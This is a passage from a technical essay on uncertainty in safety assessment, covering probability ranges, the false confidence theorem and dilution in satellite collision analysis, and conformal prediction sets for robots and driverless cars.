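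Many risk analysts reject probability ranges for the more basic reason that they lack an operational meaning. Flage, Aven and colleagues name this as one of the main objections in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*. An analyst can explain a precise degree of belief by comparing it to a random draw, as in Kaplan and Garrick's lottery basket, or by describing a bet. An analyst who gives a sensor failure a probability of 0.2 would pay 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the sensor fails, and would sell it for the same price. It is less clear what an analyst commits to by saying "between 0.1 and 0.3".

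Some defenders of precise probability, including the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan, conclude that no alternative is needed. They accept that people find it hard to state exact probabilities, but they regard this as a measurement problem, just as a table has a definite length even if someone measures it poorly. They expect that better methods of questioning experts should reduce the imprecision.

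One reply is that the bets can be extended to ranges. An analyst whose range is 0.1 to 0.3 would buy the ticket for 10 cents or less, sell it for 30 cents or more, and refuse to trade at prices in between. The comparison with a random draw can be extended too. The analyst is at least as confident of a failure as of drawing a red ball from an urn with 10% red balls, and at most as confident as of drawing one from an urn with 30%. These are definite commitments, and an analyst who cannot choose between 0.15 and 0.25 may describe their state of mind more accurately with a range than with a single number.

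The betting version also has an empty range. Schervish and colleagues consider a bookmaker who must post prices for someone who already knows the result. The bookmaker is certain to lose with a single price strictly between zero and a dollar, but can avoid any loss with separate prices, by buying at zero and selling at a dollar. No one can infer from those two prices what the bookmaker believes.

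Fröhlich and colleagues give sets of probabilities a frequentist meaning by constructing a sequence of outcomes for any given set. Such sets are therefore consistent with frequentism, but a particular fleet's journeys may not behave like the constructed sequence, so the construction gives a regulator no reason to accept the company's range.

Flage and colleagues base their own defence on the fact that the analyst and the official who has to act on the number may be different people. They think a precise degree of belief can be enough when one person does both jobs, but otherwise the result should depend as little as possible on one analyst's opinion. Suppose experts agree that a sensor fails on one trip in a million in cool weather and five in a million in hot weather, with rates in between at other temperatures, but disagree about how hot next summer will be. They can still all accept a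 range of one to five in a million for the failure rate.

Experts may find it no easier to agree on two bounds than on one number, and the range they agree on may be very wide. The range also depends on their assumptions. If they are wrong about how a sensor behaves in hot weather, the range is wrong too, even if they all agree on it.

The range also has a practical meaning, because a regulator can compare it with a limit. If the limit is one fatal crash per hundred million miles, the regulator has grounds to grant a licence when the whole range is below it and to refuse one when the whole range is above it. The company's range of 0.3 to 2 includes the limit, so the company needs more evidence or stricter conditions on where its cars can drive.

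In this use, the company has a strong reason not to report the range from 0 to 1, because it would never get a licence that way. It is tempted instead to report an upper end that is too low. One-sided calibration is the right check against that, and it does not matter here that the range from 0 to 1 would pass. But the check has the same weakness as in the 300-million-mile example, where a range that was too low would usually have passed.

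## Why a precise probability can give false assurance

A single probability is easier to compare with a limit than a range is, but it can be badly misleading when the data are poor. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) gives a clear example from satellite collision avoidance. An operator usually computes the probability of a collision from tracking data and moves the satellite if that probability exceeds a limit, often one in 10,000.

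### Two satellites on a collision course

Satellites usually pass each other so fast that we only need to consider their positions in the plane perpendicular to their relative motion. With the first satellite at the centre of this plane, the two collide if the second passes within a distance R of the centre, where R is their combined radius. Tracking measures the second satellite's position with a random error that has standard deviation σ in each direction.

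The operator centres a normal distribution on the measured position and calculates how much of it lies inside the circle of radius R. The result is highest when the measured position is exactly at the centre, and it is then

1 − exp(−R²/2σ²).

If R is 10 metres and σ is 100 metres, this maximum is 0.5%. Even if the satellites are heading straight for each other and the measurement is perfect, the operator is 99.5% sure that they will miss. Any other measurement makes the operator even more sure. Balch and colleagues put typical errors at hundreds of metres, growing to kilometres for predictions more than a week ahead.

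The table shows how the result depends on tracking quality. The middle column, from Balch and colleagues, is for a measured distance of 5R.

| Position error σ | Collision probability at a measured distance of 5R | Highest probability that any measurement could give |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6R | 0.21% | 18% |
| 3.5R | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| 20R | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 160R | 0.002% | 0.002% |

With precise tracking, the collision probability is low because the operator has good evidence of a miss. As the tracking error grows, the probability rises until σ is about 0.7 times the measured distance. It then falls, because the distribution covers such a large area that hardly any of it can lie inside the circle. Aerospace researchers call this fall probability dilution. In this range, poorer data make the situation look safer, and when σ is 160R the measured distance hardly affects the probability.

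The mathematics would be right if the satellites themselves moved at random. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide and the operator fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction. A stronger push makes a collision less likely. Tracking the satellites with a worse radar only makes the operator less sure where they are, and the chance of a collision stays the same.

Operators are used to seeing the collision probability rise and then fall as tracking improves. *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) mentions the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a recent example of dilution. It also describes a close approach between the American satellite TIMED and the defunct Cosmos 2221, in which the probability kept rising until closest approach, though the two did not collide.

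### How many collisions the limit would miss

Imagine that radar tracks the same head-on collision many times, with new random errors each time. If D is the measured distance and σ is much larger than R, the computed probability is approximately

(R²/2σ²) × exp(−D²/2σ²).

In a head-on collision, the exponential term is equally likely to take any value between zero and one, so the computed probability is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum. The share of collisions that an operator dismisses is therefore the limit divided by that maximum.

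With R at 10 metres, σ at 100 metres and a limit of one in 10,000, the share of collisions missed is 0.01% divided by 0.5%, or 2%. Carpenter and colleagues found the same share in a simulation of 10,000 predictions. An operator who thought the limit meant missing one in every 10,000 collisions would actually miss one in 50.

Balch and colleagues used simulations to test a collision-probability limit of 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, above which NASA's collision-avoidance programme treated an encounter as high risk. When the error (σ) was 10 times the two objects' combined radius (R), about 91% of collision courses exceeded the limit, whether the collision was head-on or glancing. At σ = 20R, only 64.8% of head-on collisions exceeded it. Above σ = 33.74R, none could exceed it, because the highest possible probability was below the limit. For two objects with a combined radius of 5 metres, that happens once the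 error exceeds about 170 metres.

Lowering the limit helps, but no single limit works for every encounter. To miss only 1% of head-on collisions, the operator needs a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁵ at σ = 10R and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at σ = 100R.

### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues proved that the problem extends beyond satellites. Their false confidence theorem applies to any method that turns data into an ordinary probability distribution over an unknown continuous quantity, provided the distribution's density has a finite peak. Whatever the quantity's true value, there is some false claim about it to which the method will almost always assign a probability close to 1.

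Let θ be the true value, X the random data, and Bel(A) the probability that the method gives, after seeing X, to the claim that the value lies in a set A. For every θ, and for every α and p between zero and one, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

Pr{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≥ p.

The outer probability is a frequency over repeated sets of data, while Bel(A) is a degree of belief. The proof takes four steps:

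1. Choose a height η that the peak of the density stays below in at least a share p of repeated data sets.
2. Draw a region B around θ with a size of α/η.
3. In those data sets, the probability of B is at most its size times the peak height, which is at most α.
4. Since probabilities add up to one, the claim that the value lies outside B gets at least 1 − α. This claim is false, because B contains θ.

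In the satellite problem, the probability density always peaks at 1/(2πσ²). A circle of radius R has area πR², so its probability cannot exceed R²/(2σ²), which is 0.5% at σ = 10R. For a head-on collision, the region B in the proof can be the collision circle.

### The Martin–Liu validity criterion

Balch and colleagues judge methods by a criterion from the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. It limits how often a method may give high belief to a false claim. For every α, and for every set A that does not contain θ, it requires

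Pr{Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α} ≤ α.

A false claim may therefore receive a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of repeated data sets, and a belief of 99% or more in at most 1%.

Ordinary probabilities cannot meet this requirement for every claim. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (Martin, 2016) explains that a continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single value, including the true value θ. The false claim that the quantity differs from θ therefore always gets a belief of 100%.

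A method that meets the criterion must therefore be able to assign a claim and its opposite beliefs that add up to less than one. A 95% confidence region does this if we assign 95% belief to every claim that holds throughout the region and zero to every other claim. A false claim can then get 95% belief only when the region excludes the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time. If the region includes both collisions and misses, the operator has zero belief in both collision and safety. In credal set terms, both have a lower probability of zero and an upper probability of one.

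Few people need protection against every possible false claim. Martin accepts that an analyst with one question can check the method for that question alone, but argues that people who write general statistical software cannot know what questions its users will ask.

For satellites, Balch and colleagues propose drawing an ellipsoid around each object's estimated position and moving the satellite if the ellipsoids overlap, after allowing for the objects' physical size. Ellipsoids that extend four standard deviations each contain the true position about 99.9% of the time. At most 0.227% of collision courses would go undetected, provided the errors are normal and unbiased.

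Carpenter and colleagues instead use a p-value, which measures how compatible the data are with a collision. For a test of an exact head-on collision, it is exp(−D²/2σ²), and the operator dismisses the encounter only if this value is very small. The usual collision probability is roughly this p-value multiplied by R²/2σ², and that multiplier causes the dilution. As tracking gets worse, the p-value approaches one, meaning the data cannot rule out a collision, while the collision probability approaches zero.

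### Claims that exclude only a tiny region

One could object that the theorem's proof depends on a contrived claim, since anyone can draw a region so small that no sensible method would give it much probability, and then note that the true value happened to be inside. Balch and colleagues agree that nobody would seek out such a claim, but reply that the problem determines which question a risk analyst has to answer. In a satellite collision analysis, for example, the size of the region depends on the size of the satellites.

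Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of affected claims is no cause for alarm by itself. They looked for cases where the excluded region is large, and found the worst ones in calculations that combine several unknown quantities. In one example, the true means of two quantities are 0.1 and 0.01, so their ratio is 10. An analyst takes 100 measurements of each, with a standard deviation of one, and uses a standard prior. In more than 80% of repeated experiments, the analyst assigns a probability of at most 5% to the ratio lying between 6 and 14. The problem is hard because the second mean is much smaller than its standard error, but the excluded region from 6 to 14 is not tiny.

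### The typical encounter

A low collision probability may be correct for encounters in general. Most objects that pass near a satellite miss it, and the usual formula gives the Bayesian probability of collision for someone who initially considers every position in the encounter plane equally likely. If true positions are distributed evenly, the objects are on a collision course in 0.5% of encounters with a computed probability of 0.5%, so an operator is right to be 99.5% sure that such an encounter is safe.

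Martin accepts that false confidence is not a concern when the prior is based on genuine information. Balch and colleagues doubt that satellite operators will have such a prior soon. They think someone could estimate the overall collision rate, but it is unclear to them how to turn this into a prior for the positions in each encounter. Carpenter and colleagues are more hopeful, and outline a way to estimate a prior from past encounters. Their calculations with a uniform prior limited to the volume that operators screen also support the usual assumption that this volume is infinite.

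Even with a perfectly calibrated probability, an operator must choose which errors to limit. Suppose ten million encounters have true positions distributed evenly over a circle of radius 1,000R, where R is the radius of the collision circle, so that about ten are on a collision course. One operator moves the satellite when the collision probability exceeds one in 10,000. Another moves it whenever a 95% confidence region overlaps the collision circle.

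| Position error | Rule | Manoeuvres | Collisions missed, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100R | Collision probability | None | 10 |
| 100R | Confidence region | About 600,000 | 0.5 |
| 10R | Collision probability | About 7,800 | 0.2 |
| 10R | Confidence region | About 6,500 | 0.4 |

With poor tracking, the first operator dismisses every encounter and is wrong about only one in a million, but misses all ten collisions. The second prevents nearly all of them, but makes more than 60,000 manoeuvres for each one it prevents. The probability rule limits the share of dismissed encounters that end in a collision, while the confidence rule limits the share of collisions that the operator dismisses. A frequentist can defend either aim. With tracking ten times as precise, the two rules give similar results, so improving the data would help far more than improving the rule.

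### The defence of confidence distributions

In *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020) argue that the Bayesian calculation is at fault and that a distribution can still represent the uncertainty. A confidence distribution looks like a Bayesian posterior, but its one-sided statements have the correct error rate by construction. For satellites, the confidence that the true distance is at most d is the probability of measuring a distance at least as large as the one observed if the true distance were exactly d.

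Cunen and colleagues simulated satellites with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99, so they just collide. As the measurement error grew, the Bayesian method assigned a higher probability to a miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of the simulated data sets, however large the error was. In one example with a measured distance of 5 and an error of 2.5, the confidence in a collision was 22%, while the Bayesian probability was just under 5%.

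In *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!*, Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) reply that the theorem covers confidence distributions too. If the true distance is 2, the confidence distribution tends to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is below 1.5 or above 2.5. They add that beliefs that do not sum to one are not automatically safe either, since one type of confidence box also gives too much belief to some false claims.

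Cunen and colleagues have the stronger argument on the practical question. A satellite operator only needs to know whether the distance is below R, which is a one-sided question, and Martin and colleagues concede this. Their objection matters to an analyst who treats the confidence distribution as an ordinary probability distribution and uses it to answer other questions.

### What NASA's practitioners do, and what the remedy costs

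The NASA programme's analysts know about dilution and still use the collision probability. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman compare the problem to judging whether two cars in a large car park are side by side. Knowing that the cars are at opposite ends is good evidence that they are not. Someone who knows only that both cars are in the car park will also think it unlikely, but has no evidence about where either car is parked. The three analysts therefore label a low probability from poor data "No Conclusion" instead of "Safe".

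They nevertheless recommend leaving the satellite where it is in such cases. A manoeuvre has its own risks, such as a stuck thruster, and interrupts the satellite's work, so they want evidence of danger before moving it. They also point out that about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, and that operators accept this risk whenever they launch. Balch and colleagues call this an ill-advised tolerance of blind risk. The comparison with untracked debris is indeed weak, because operators can do nothing about that debris but can ask for better tracking of an object that has been detected.

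The argument based on the burden of taking action is much stronger. Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA satellites in 2017 and 2018 and counted the diluted cases in which each rule would call for action. One rule, the maximum probability, replaces the estimated error with the smaller error that gives the highest probability of collision.

| Time before closest approach | Collision probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | Overlap with a 95% region |
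|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

Operators usually have to decide about two days ahead, when the overlap rule would call for 7.6 times as many manoeuvres as the usual rule. Hejduk and colleagues consider this unsustainable and expected new radar to add many more poorly tracked objects. Balch and colleagues reply that an overlap is primarily a reason to collect more data, though they concede that current tracking may not allow an acceptable balance. They also disclose that Balch's company has developed a proprietary algorithm for computing collision risk.

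Using the maximum probability is less demanding but gives no guarantee. When the error σ is equal in both directions, the maximum is about 0.37R²/D², which falls below one in 10,000 once the measured distance D exceeds 61R. If σ is 100R, about 83% of head-on collisions will have a measured distance greater than 61R, and an operator who uses one in 10,000 as the threshold will dismiss them.

A larger test also produced many extra alarms. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* applied a p-value for the miss distance to 76,225 real encounters. With a limit of one in 10,000 for both measures, the p-value flagged all 315 encounters that the collision probability flagged and 11,261 others. Raising the p-value's limit to 0.1 cut the extra alarms to 5,010, but it then missed 79 encounters that the collision probability had flagged. Repeating the calculation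 with position errors a tenth as large reduced the extra alarms at the one-in-10,000 limit to 1,594. None of the encounters ended in a collision, so the test could not measure how many collisions either rule would catch.

### Which safety judgements are affected

Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, finds that if the measurement errors are normal and the dangerous region is convex and curved, like a disc, the claim that the true position lies outside the region tends to get too high a probability. For example, if the true position is on the edge of a disc whose radius equals the measurement error, the claim that it lies outside the disc always gets a probability above 60%.

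A driverless car can have the same problem with obstacles. Suppose the car's path is two metres wide and a fallen box lies ahead. If the sideways error of the measurement is half a metre, the calculated probability that the box is in the path can reach 95%. If the error is five metres, the probability can't exceed 16%, even when the box is directly in front of the car. Dilution is slower than for satellites because the path is narrow in only one direction. The car also gets new measurements as it approaches, so the false assurance is dangerous mainly if it lasts until it is too late to brake.

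*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) discusses this danger for robots that move among pedestrians. Such a robot rejects any path on which the collision probability exceeds a limit. If it overestimates its uncertainty, it may stop moving altogether because every path looks risky. Extreme overestimates can spread the probability over so wide an area that the collision probability falls below the limit and the robot accepts an unsafe path. For example, if the combined radius is half a metre and the limit is 1% at each moment, no single pedestrian can make the robot reject a path once the position error exceeds about 3.5 metres. Serfling and colleagues recommend checking predicted collision risks against actual collisions in simulation, using measures such as the Brier score.

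Some of the uncertainty about a pedestrian is aleatory, however. A pedestrian who might walk in any direction is less likely to end up at one particular spot, so a lower collision probability is correct. Only the uncertainty that comes from poor measurement gives false assurance.

One-sided judgements about a single quantity do not have this structure. Suppose a car must decide whether a wall is further away than its braking distance. The dangerous region includes every shorter distance, so it is not small. As the measurement gets worse, the car's confidence that it can stop moves towards 50%, which fairly reflects its ignorance. If the wall is exactly at the braking distance, only 5% of repeated measurements will make the car more than 95% sure that it can stop. *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023) proves that a fairly general class of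 claims is free of false confidence, and in Martin's account these claims are essentially the linear ones.

The driverless company's claim that its fatal-crash rate is below a limit is also one-sided, so with too few miles, the upper bound is too high to be reassuring. A badly chosen prior can still make the company overconfident, but the one-sided form of the claim is not the cause.

Claims about redundant systems need more care. Suppose a car is in danger only if two independent braking systems both fail. The probability of danger is then the product of two uncertain failure probabilities. The pairs of probabilities whose product exceeds a limit form a convex, curved region, so the reassuring claim that the product is below the limit corresponds to a region of the shape Martin warns about. The effect is small when engineers know both probabilities precisely. When they don't, they can simulate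 test results for a pair of systems exactly at the limit and count how often their method declares the car safe with high confidence.

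## Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage in autonomous systems

A calculated collision probability can fall simply because the tracking has got worse. A prediction set instead grows as forecasts become less accurate, so the car has to keep clear of more road. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, builds such sets with guaranteed coverage and requires no prior belief or assumption about the shape of the error distribution.

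### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the driverless company has software that forecasts where a pedestrian will be in one second. In the simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, its engineers take four steps:

1. They set aside n recorded cases that the software did not learn from.
2. For each case they measure the distance between the forecast and the pedestrian's actual position. This distance is the score.
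3. They choose a permitted error rate α, sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For a new pedestrian, they output every position within a distance q of the forecast.

With 99 recorded cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 40 centimetres, the prediction set is a disc with a radius of 40 centimetres.

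The coverage guarantee requires the n recorded scores and the new score to be exchangeable. This has to be true of the pedestrians and of the way the engineers collected the cases, not just of an analyst's beliefs. The proof is then short:

1. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1 among all the scores, if there are no ties.
2. The pedestrian's new position is in the set exactly when the new score is at most q, which happens exactly when its rank is at most k.
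3. The probability of this is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

Ties can only raise the coverage. Javanmardi and colleagues point out that without ties, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so it is at most slightly above the level the engineers asked for.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. Software that forecasts poorly still achieves 90% coverage, but with a larger disc, which may leave the car no room to drive.

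The 90% is a frequency over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the choice of the 99 recorded cases. Once the engineers have fixed those cases, the true coverage of their disc may be higher or lower. If the cases are independent, the true coverage has about a 6% chance of being below 85%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, warn that despite the guarantee, an unusual batch of data can lead to misses on nearly all future cases. More data make this less likely. With 4,000 independent cases, the true coverage typically differs from 90% by about half a percentage point.

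### A robot among moving obstacles

In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) applied the method to a simulated robot that balances on a ball and has to avoid moving obstacles. The robot forecasts each obstacle's path for the next 2.5 seconds, in 25 steps, by assuming that the obstacle will keep its current velocity. Vu and Nguyen recorded 200 obstacle paths and made 20 forecasts on each, which gave 4,000 errors for every step. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the radius q at each step was the 3,601st smallest error. It grew from 1.7 centimetres for the obstacle's current position to 18 centimetres at one second and 61 centimetres at 2.5 seconds.

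The robot plans a path that stays at least q + r from each forecast position, where r allows for the size of the robot and the obstacle and for errors in following the plan. If the obstacle is within q of its forecast position, then by the triangle inequality it is at least r from the robot's planned position, so they do not touch.

On new simulated paths, measured coverage was between 89.3% and 91.0% at every step, compared with the stated 90%. In 30 random crossings, enlarging the obstacles eliminated the collisions that occurred when the robot treated its forecasts as exact. In a longer run on a closed track, it only reduced the number of collisions.

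The agreement is good, but the conditions were favourable because the test paths came from the same simulator as the recorded ones. Vu and Nguyen note that the 20 forecasts on one path are correlated, so exchangeability holds only approximately. When they confined the obstacles to an arena, they had to calibrate again, and the radius at 2.5 seconds rose to 72 centimetres. Real pedestrians may also step aside or stop when they see the robot, and paths recorded without a robot would not show this.

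The coverage guarantee applies to forecasts, not collisions. An obstacle that leaves its predicted region usually goes somewhere the robot is not, so 90% coverage does not imply a collision in one case out of ten. Estimating the collision rate also requires knowing how often such an obstacle ends up in the robot's way.

### When the crowd changes

In *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*, Li, Guo and Li (2026) tested a robot in simulated crowds that behaved differently from those it had trained on. In one test, pedestrians crossed its route at about 1.8 metres per second, faster than any in training. In another, streams of pedestrians merged in front of it.

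The recorded errors were then no longer exchangeable with the new ones, so Li and colleagues adjusted the size of the sets as the robot moved. In the basic form of this method, the robot updates q after each forecast by

q ← q + γ(m − α),

where m is one after a miss and zero otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. With α at 10%, a miss increases q nine times as much as a hit reduces it, so q stays level only if one forecast in ten misses. Adding up the updates over T forecasts shows that the share of misses differs from α by exactly the total change in q divided by γT. If q stays within fixed limits, this difference shrinks to zero, however the pedestrians behave.

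Li and colleagues compared circular sets with ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest recent errors. The stated coverage was 90% throughout.

| Crowd | Forecast steps ahead | Measured coverage, circles | Measured coverage, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 1 | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| Crossing | 2 | 73.0% | 79.1% |
| Merging | 1 | 82.9% | 87.1% |
| Merging | 2 | 85.3% | 87.9% |

These figures are averages over each run. At one moment in the crossing crowd, the circles covered only 52% of the pedestrians. When the robot used ellipses, it collided with someone in 21% of its runs through that crowd, compared with 2% in a familiar crowd.

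The guarantee failed partly because Li and colleagues capped the size of the sets to leave the robot room to move. With a cap, q cannot keep growing after repeated misses, so the argument about the long-run share of misses no longer applies.

Sets without a cap cause the opposite problem. In *CoCoNav*, Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that an earlier planner with adaptive sets took 102 seconds to get through a simulated crowd of eight oncoming pedestrians, and most of its runs timed out. Their own planner took 39 seconds. It uses the sets as a penalty when searching for a path, then checks the chosen path against them and tries slowing, turning or braking if the check fails. They prove an upper limit on the long-run share of moments at which the robot comes too close to someone. The limit is the sum of α, the share of moments at which the robot had lost track of a pedestrian or had no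 path that passed the check, and an allowance that shrinks as the robot keeps going.

That allowance shrinks very slowly. If the method's main tuning constant is one, the allowance is still about 11 percentage points after a million steps. Long-run coverage also guarantees little about the predictions for any particular pedestrian. For example, a robot would have exactly 90% coverage if nine of every ten prediction sets included every possible location and the tenth was empty.

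### One error in a hundred million

For rare failures, the trouble starts with the position k. A recorded score in position k exists only if k is at most n, which requires

α ≥ 1/(n + 1).

The 4,000 cases in the ballbot study cannot support an error rate α below about one in 4,000. With a smaller α, the engineers would need a score larger than any they have recorded, and only the set of all possible positions would keep the guarantee. An error rate of 10⁻⁸ needs about 100 million cases, the same order of magnitude as the zero-failure bound requires.

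The zero-failure bound needs three times as many cases as the conformal guarantee because the bound holds with 95% confidence, whereas the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of records. With 100 million cases and an α of 10⁻⁸, q is the largest recorded error, and there is about a 37% chance that the disc built from the engineers' records has a miss rate above 10⁻⁸.

A disc based on the largest error in 100 million forecasts may be too large to be useful. That error might come from a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, or from a mistake in the records. If the error was 15 metres, the car would have to stay 15 metres from every pedestrian's forecast position, and it could not drive down an ordinary street.

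### Dividing the error among many steps

A robot that follows a path for 2.5 seconds needs its predictions to hold at all 25 steps. Coverage of 90% at each step guarantees nothing about the whole path, because 25 error rates of 10% add up to more than 100%. If misses at different steps were independent, all 25 prediction regions would contain the obstacle only about 7% of the time. In practice, misses tend to occur together, because an obstacle that turns unexpectedly stays outside its predicted regions for several steps.

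The safe remedy is to give each step an equal share of the permitted error rate, α/N for N steps. The probability of at least one miss cannot exceed the sum of the steps' miss probabilities, so it is at most α whether or not the misses are related. For 90% coverage of the whole path, each step in the ballbot study would need an error rate of 0.4%. The robot would then use the 3,985th smallest of the 4,000 errors, ignoring the 15 largest instead of the 399 largest.

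For a total error rate of 10⁻⁸ over 25 steps, each step is allowed an error rate of 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the engineers need 2.5 billion recorded paths. A robot that makes a new plan ten times a second makes 36,000 plans in an hour. Even if only one pedestrian is in view and only the first step of each plan matters, because the robot replaces the plan before the second step, keeping the probability of any miss in that hour below 10⁻⁸ would take 3.6 trillion cases.

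Engineers can avoid the division within a single forecast by giving each recorded path one score, such as its largest error relative to the usual error at that step. One quantile then covers all 25 steps together. Engineers still need about 1/α recorded paths.

### Average coverage and coverage at night

The guarantee is an average over all the situations in which the car makes forecasts. Suppose 98% of the company's forecasts concern pedestrians by day and have 96% coverage, while the other 2% concern pedestrians at night and have 46%. The average is

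0.98 × 0.96 + 0.02 × 0.46 = 0.95.

The company can correctly state that its coverage is 95%, even though more than half of the pedestrians at night fall outside their predicted regions. This can easily happen when the same radius is used in every situation. Daytime errors are small and numerous, so they determine the quantile, and the resulting disc is slightly too large by day and much too small at night.

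Ideally, coverage would be 95% in every situation, down to the exact light, speed and distance from the kerb, but no useful method can guarantee this without further assumptions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) describes proofs by Vovk and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman that any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length whenever the data come from a non-discrete distribution.

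An exact combination of conditions has almost certainly never occurred in the records. Pedestrians might behave quite differently within a tiny range of conditions around it, and the records would look the same. A method that guarantees 95% coverage for that combination, however people behave, must therefore allow for any position. Statisticians can avoid this by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly between similar situations, but then coverage in each situation is guaranteed only in the limit of infinite data.

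#### Grouping the data

*A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests that the simplest compromise may be to require coverage within groups. If the company calibrates night and day separately, it gets 95% coverage in each, with a larger disc at night and a smaller one by day. Groups may also overlap, as "night", "rain" and "children" do. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives a randomised method with exact coverage for any finite collection of groups that the engineers specify in advance.

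The collection of groups has to be limited, because a guarantee for every possible group would have to hold even for groups that contain a single situation. *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning* (2023) therefore considers only restricted families of groups. Someone must decide beforehand which differences matter, just as a regulator has to choose a reference class. If nobody specifies wheelchair users as a group, the method gives them no separate coverage guarantee.

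Each group also needs enough data of its own. An error rate of 5% requires at least 19 cases at night, or about 950 cases in all if 2% of them are at night. At that same share, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ requires 100 million cases at night, or five billion in all.

#### Reweighting the data

Suppose the company moves to a city where 20% of forecasts concern pedestrians at night. If its coverage is still 96% by day and 46% at night, the average falls from 95% to 86%. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of situations changes while the distribution of outcomes in each situation stays the same (*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, 2024).

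The company can restore the average coverage without collecting new outcomes by reweighting the old ones. Night cases are ten times as common in the new city, so each recorded night case gets a weight of 10, and each day case gets 80/98, or about 0.82. The engineers then choose q so that the cases with errors smaller than q carry 95% of the total weight, with a small correction for the new case. *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the guarantee still holds if the company estimates the new mix accurately, and bounds the effect of errors in that estimate.

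Reweighting restores only average coverage, so coverage at night may still be lower than by day. It also cannot correct for a change in behaviour. If people in the new city cross wherever they like, weighting the old records by time of day will not make the records match their behaviour.

### Learned models of human drivers

Some researchers instead try to learn a model of how people's behaviour varies in each situation and use it to calculate the rare cases. Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021), in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, tested whether such models are accurate at the error rates that safety requires. They noted that a car with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a safety violation every ten seconds would average one about every three hours. Human drivers do better than one in ten million, and Cheng and colleagues argued for a target of one in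 a hundred million. None of the methods they surveyed that gave explicit guarantees had used an error rate below one in a thousand.

Their data came from highD, a collection of vehicle paths recorded by drones above German motorways. They made the task unrealistically easy by testing only on situations that had close matches in the training data, giving the models each driver's target lane, and forecasting only two seconds ahead.

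The most common models, which are based on the normal distribution, were reasonable at error rates of 1% or more. Below that, drivers left the predicted region far more often than the models implied. Mixtures of up to four normal distributions did no better, because rare manoeuvres such as sudden swerves do not follow a normal distribution, a mismatch that more data cannot correct. At an error rate of about 10⁻⁷, the predicted region for a car also spread into the neighbouring lanes, so nobody could drive beside it.

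Cheng and colleagues also tried quantile regression, which learns the boundary of the region directly without assuming a particular curve. It worked well for error rates above 10% but quickly got worse below that. The smallest error rate at which it was accurate fell in proportion to the amount of training data. If this trend continued, an error rate of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of data. All the vehicles in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, but it agrees with a theoretical lower bound on the data needed to learn a boundary.

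Conformal prediction appears to need much less data. At 100 kilometres an hour, 100 million ten-second stretches come to about 28 million kilometres, and the largest driverless fleet has already driven more than ten times as far. The method needs less data because it adjusts only one number and guarantees only average coverage, whereas Cheng and colleagues wanted a boundary with the right shape in each situation. A fleet could therefore collect enough data for an average guarantee at 10⁻⁸ per forecast, provided that its cases were exchangeable, but the prediction region would probably be too large to drive around.

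Cheng and colleagues proposed replacing learned bounds with explicit rules, which they call assume-guarantee contracts. A contract might forbid a driver from slowing down as if to let another car merge and then accelerating into it. Each car obeys the rule and assumes others do too. The software can still learn what drivers usually do, while the rules limit how dangerous the rare cases can be.

This would make the car's planning problem manageable and make it clearer who was at fault after a crash. It would not remove the rare event, because drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers break rules. To estimate a crash rate, the company would still have to count how often they do so in front of its cars. Proof that its own cars always keep to the contract would not be enough, because its claim covers crashes regardless of fault.

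### From prediction sets to credal sets

A single prediction set does not show which outcomes inside it are more plausible. Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, adds that the size of a set can rank situations by uncertainty but cannot measure it, since a set twice as large does not mean twice the uncertainty. Several researchers have tried to get more information from the method by turning its output into a credal set.

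They start from the p-value of each possible outcome y. If s(y) is the score that y would have if it happened, its p-value is

π(y) = (1 + the number of recorded scores that are at least s(y)) / (n + 1).

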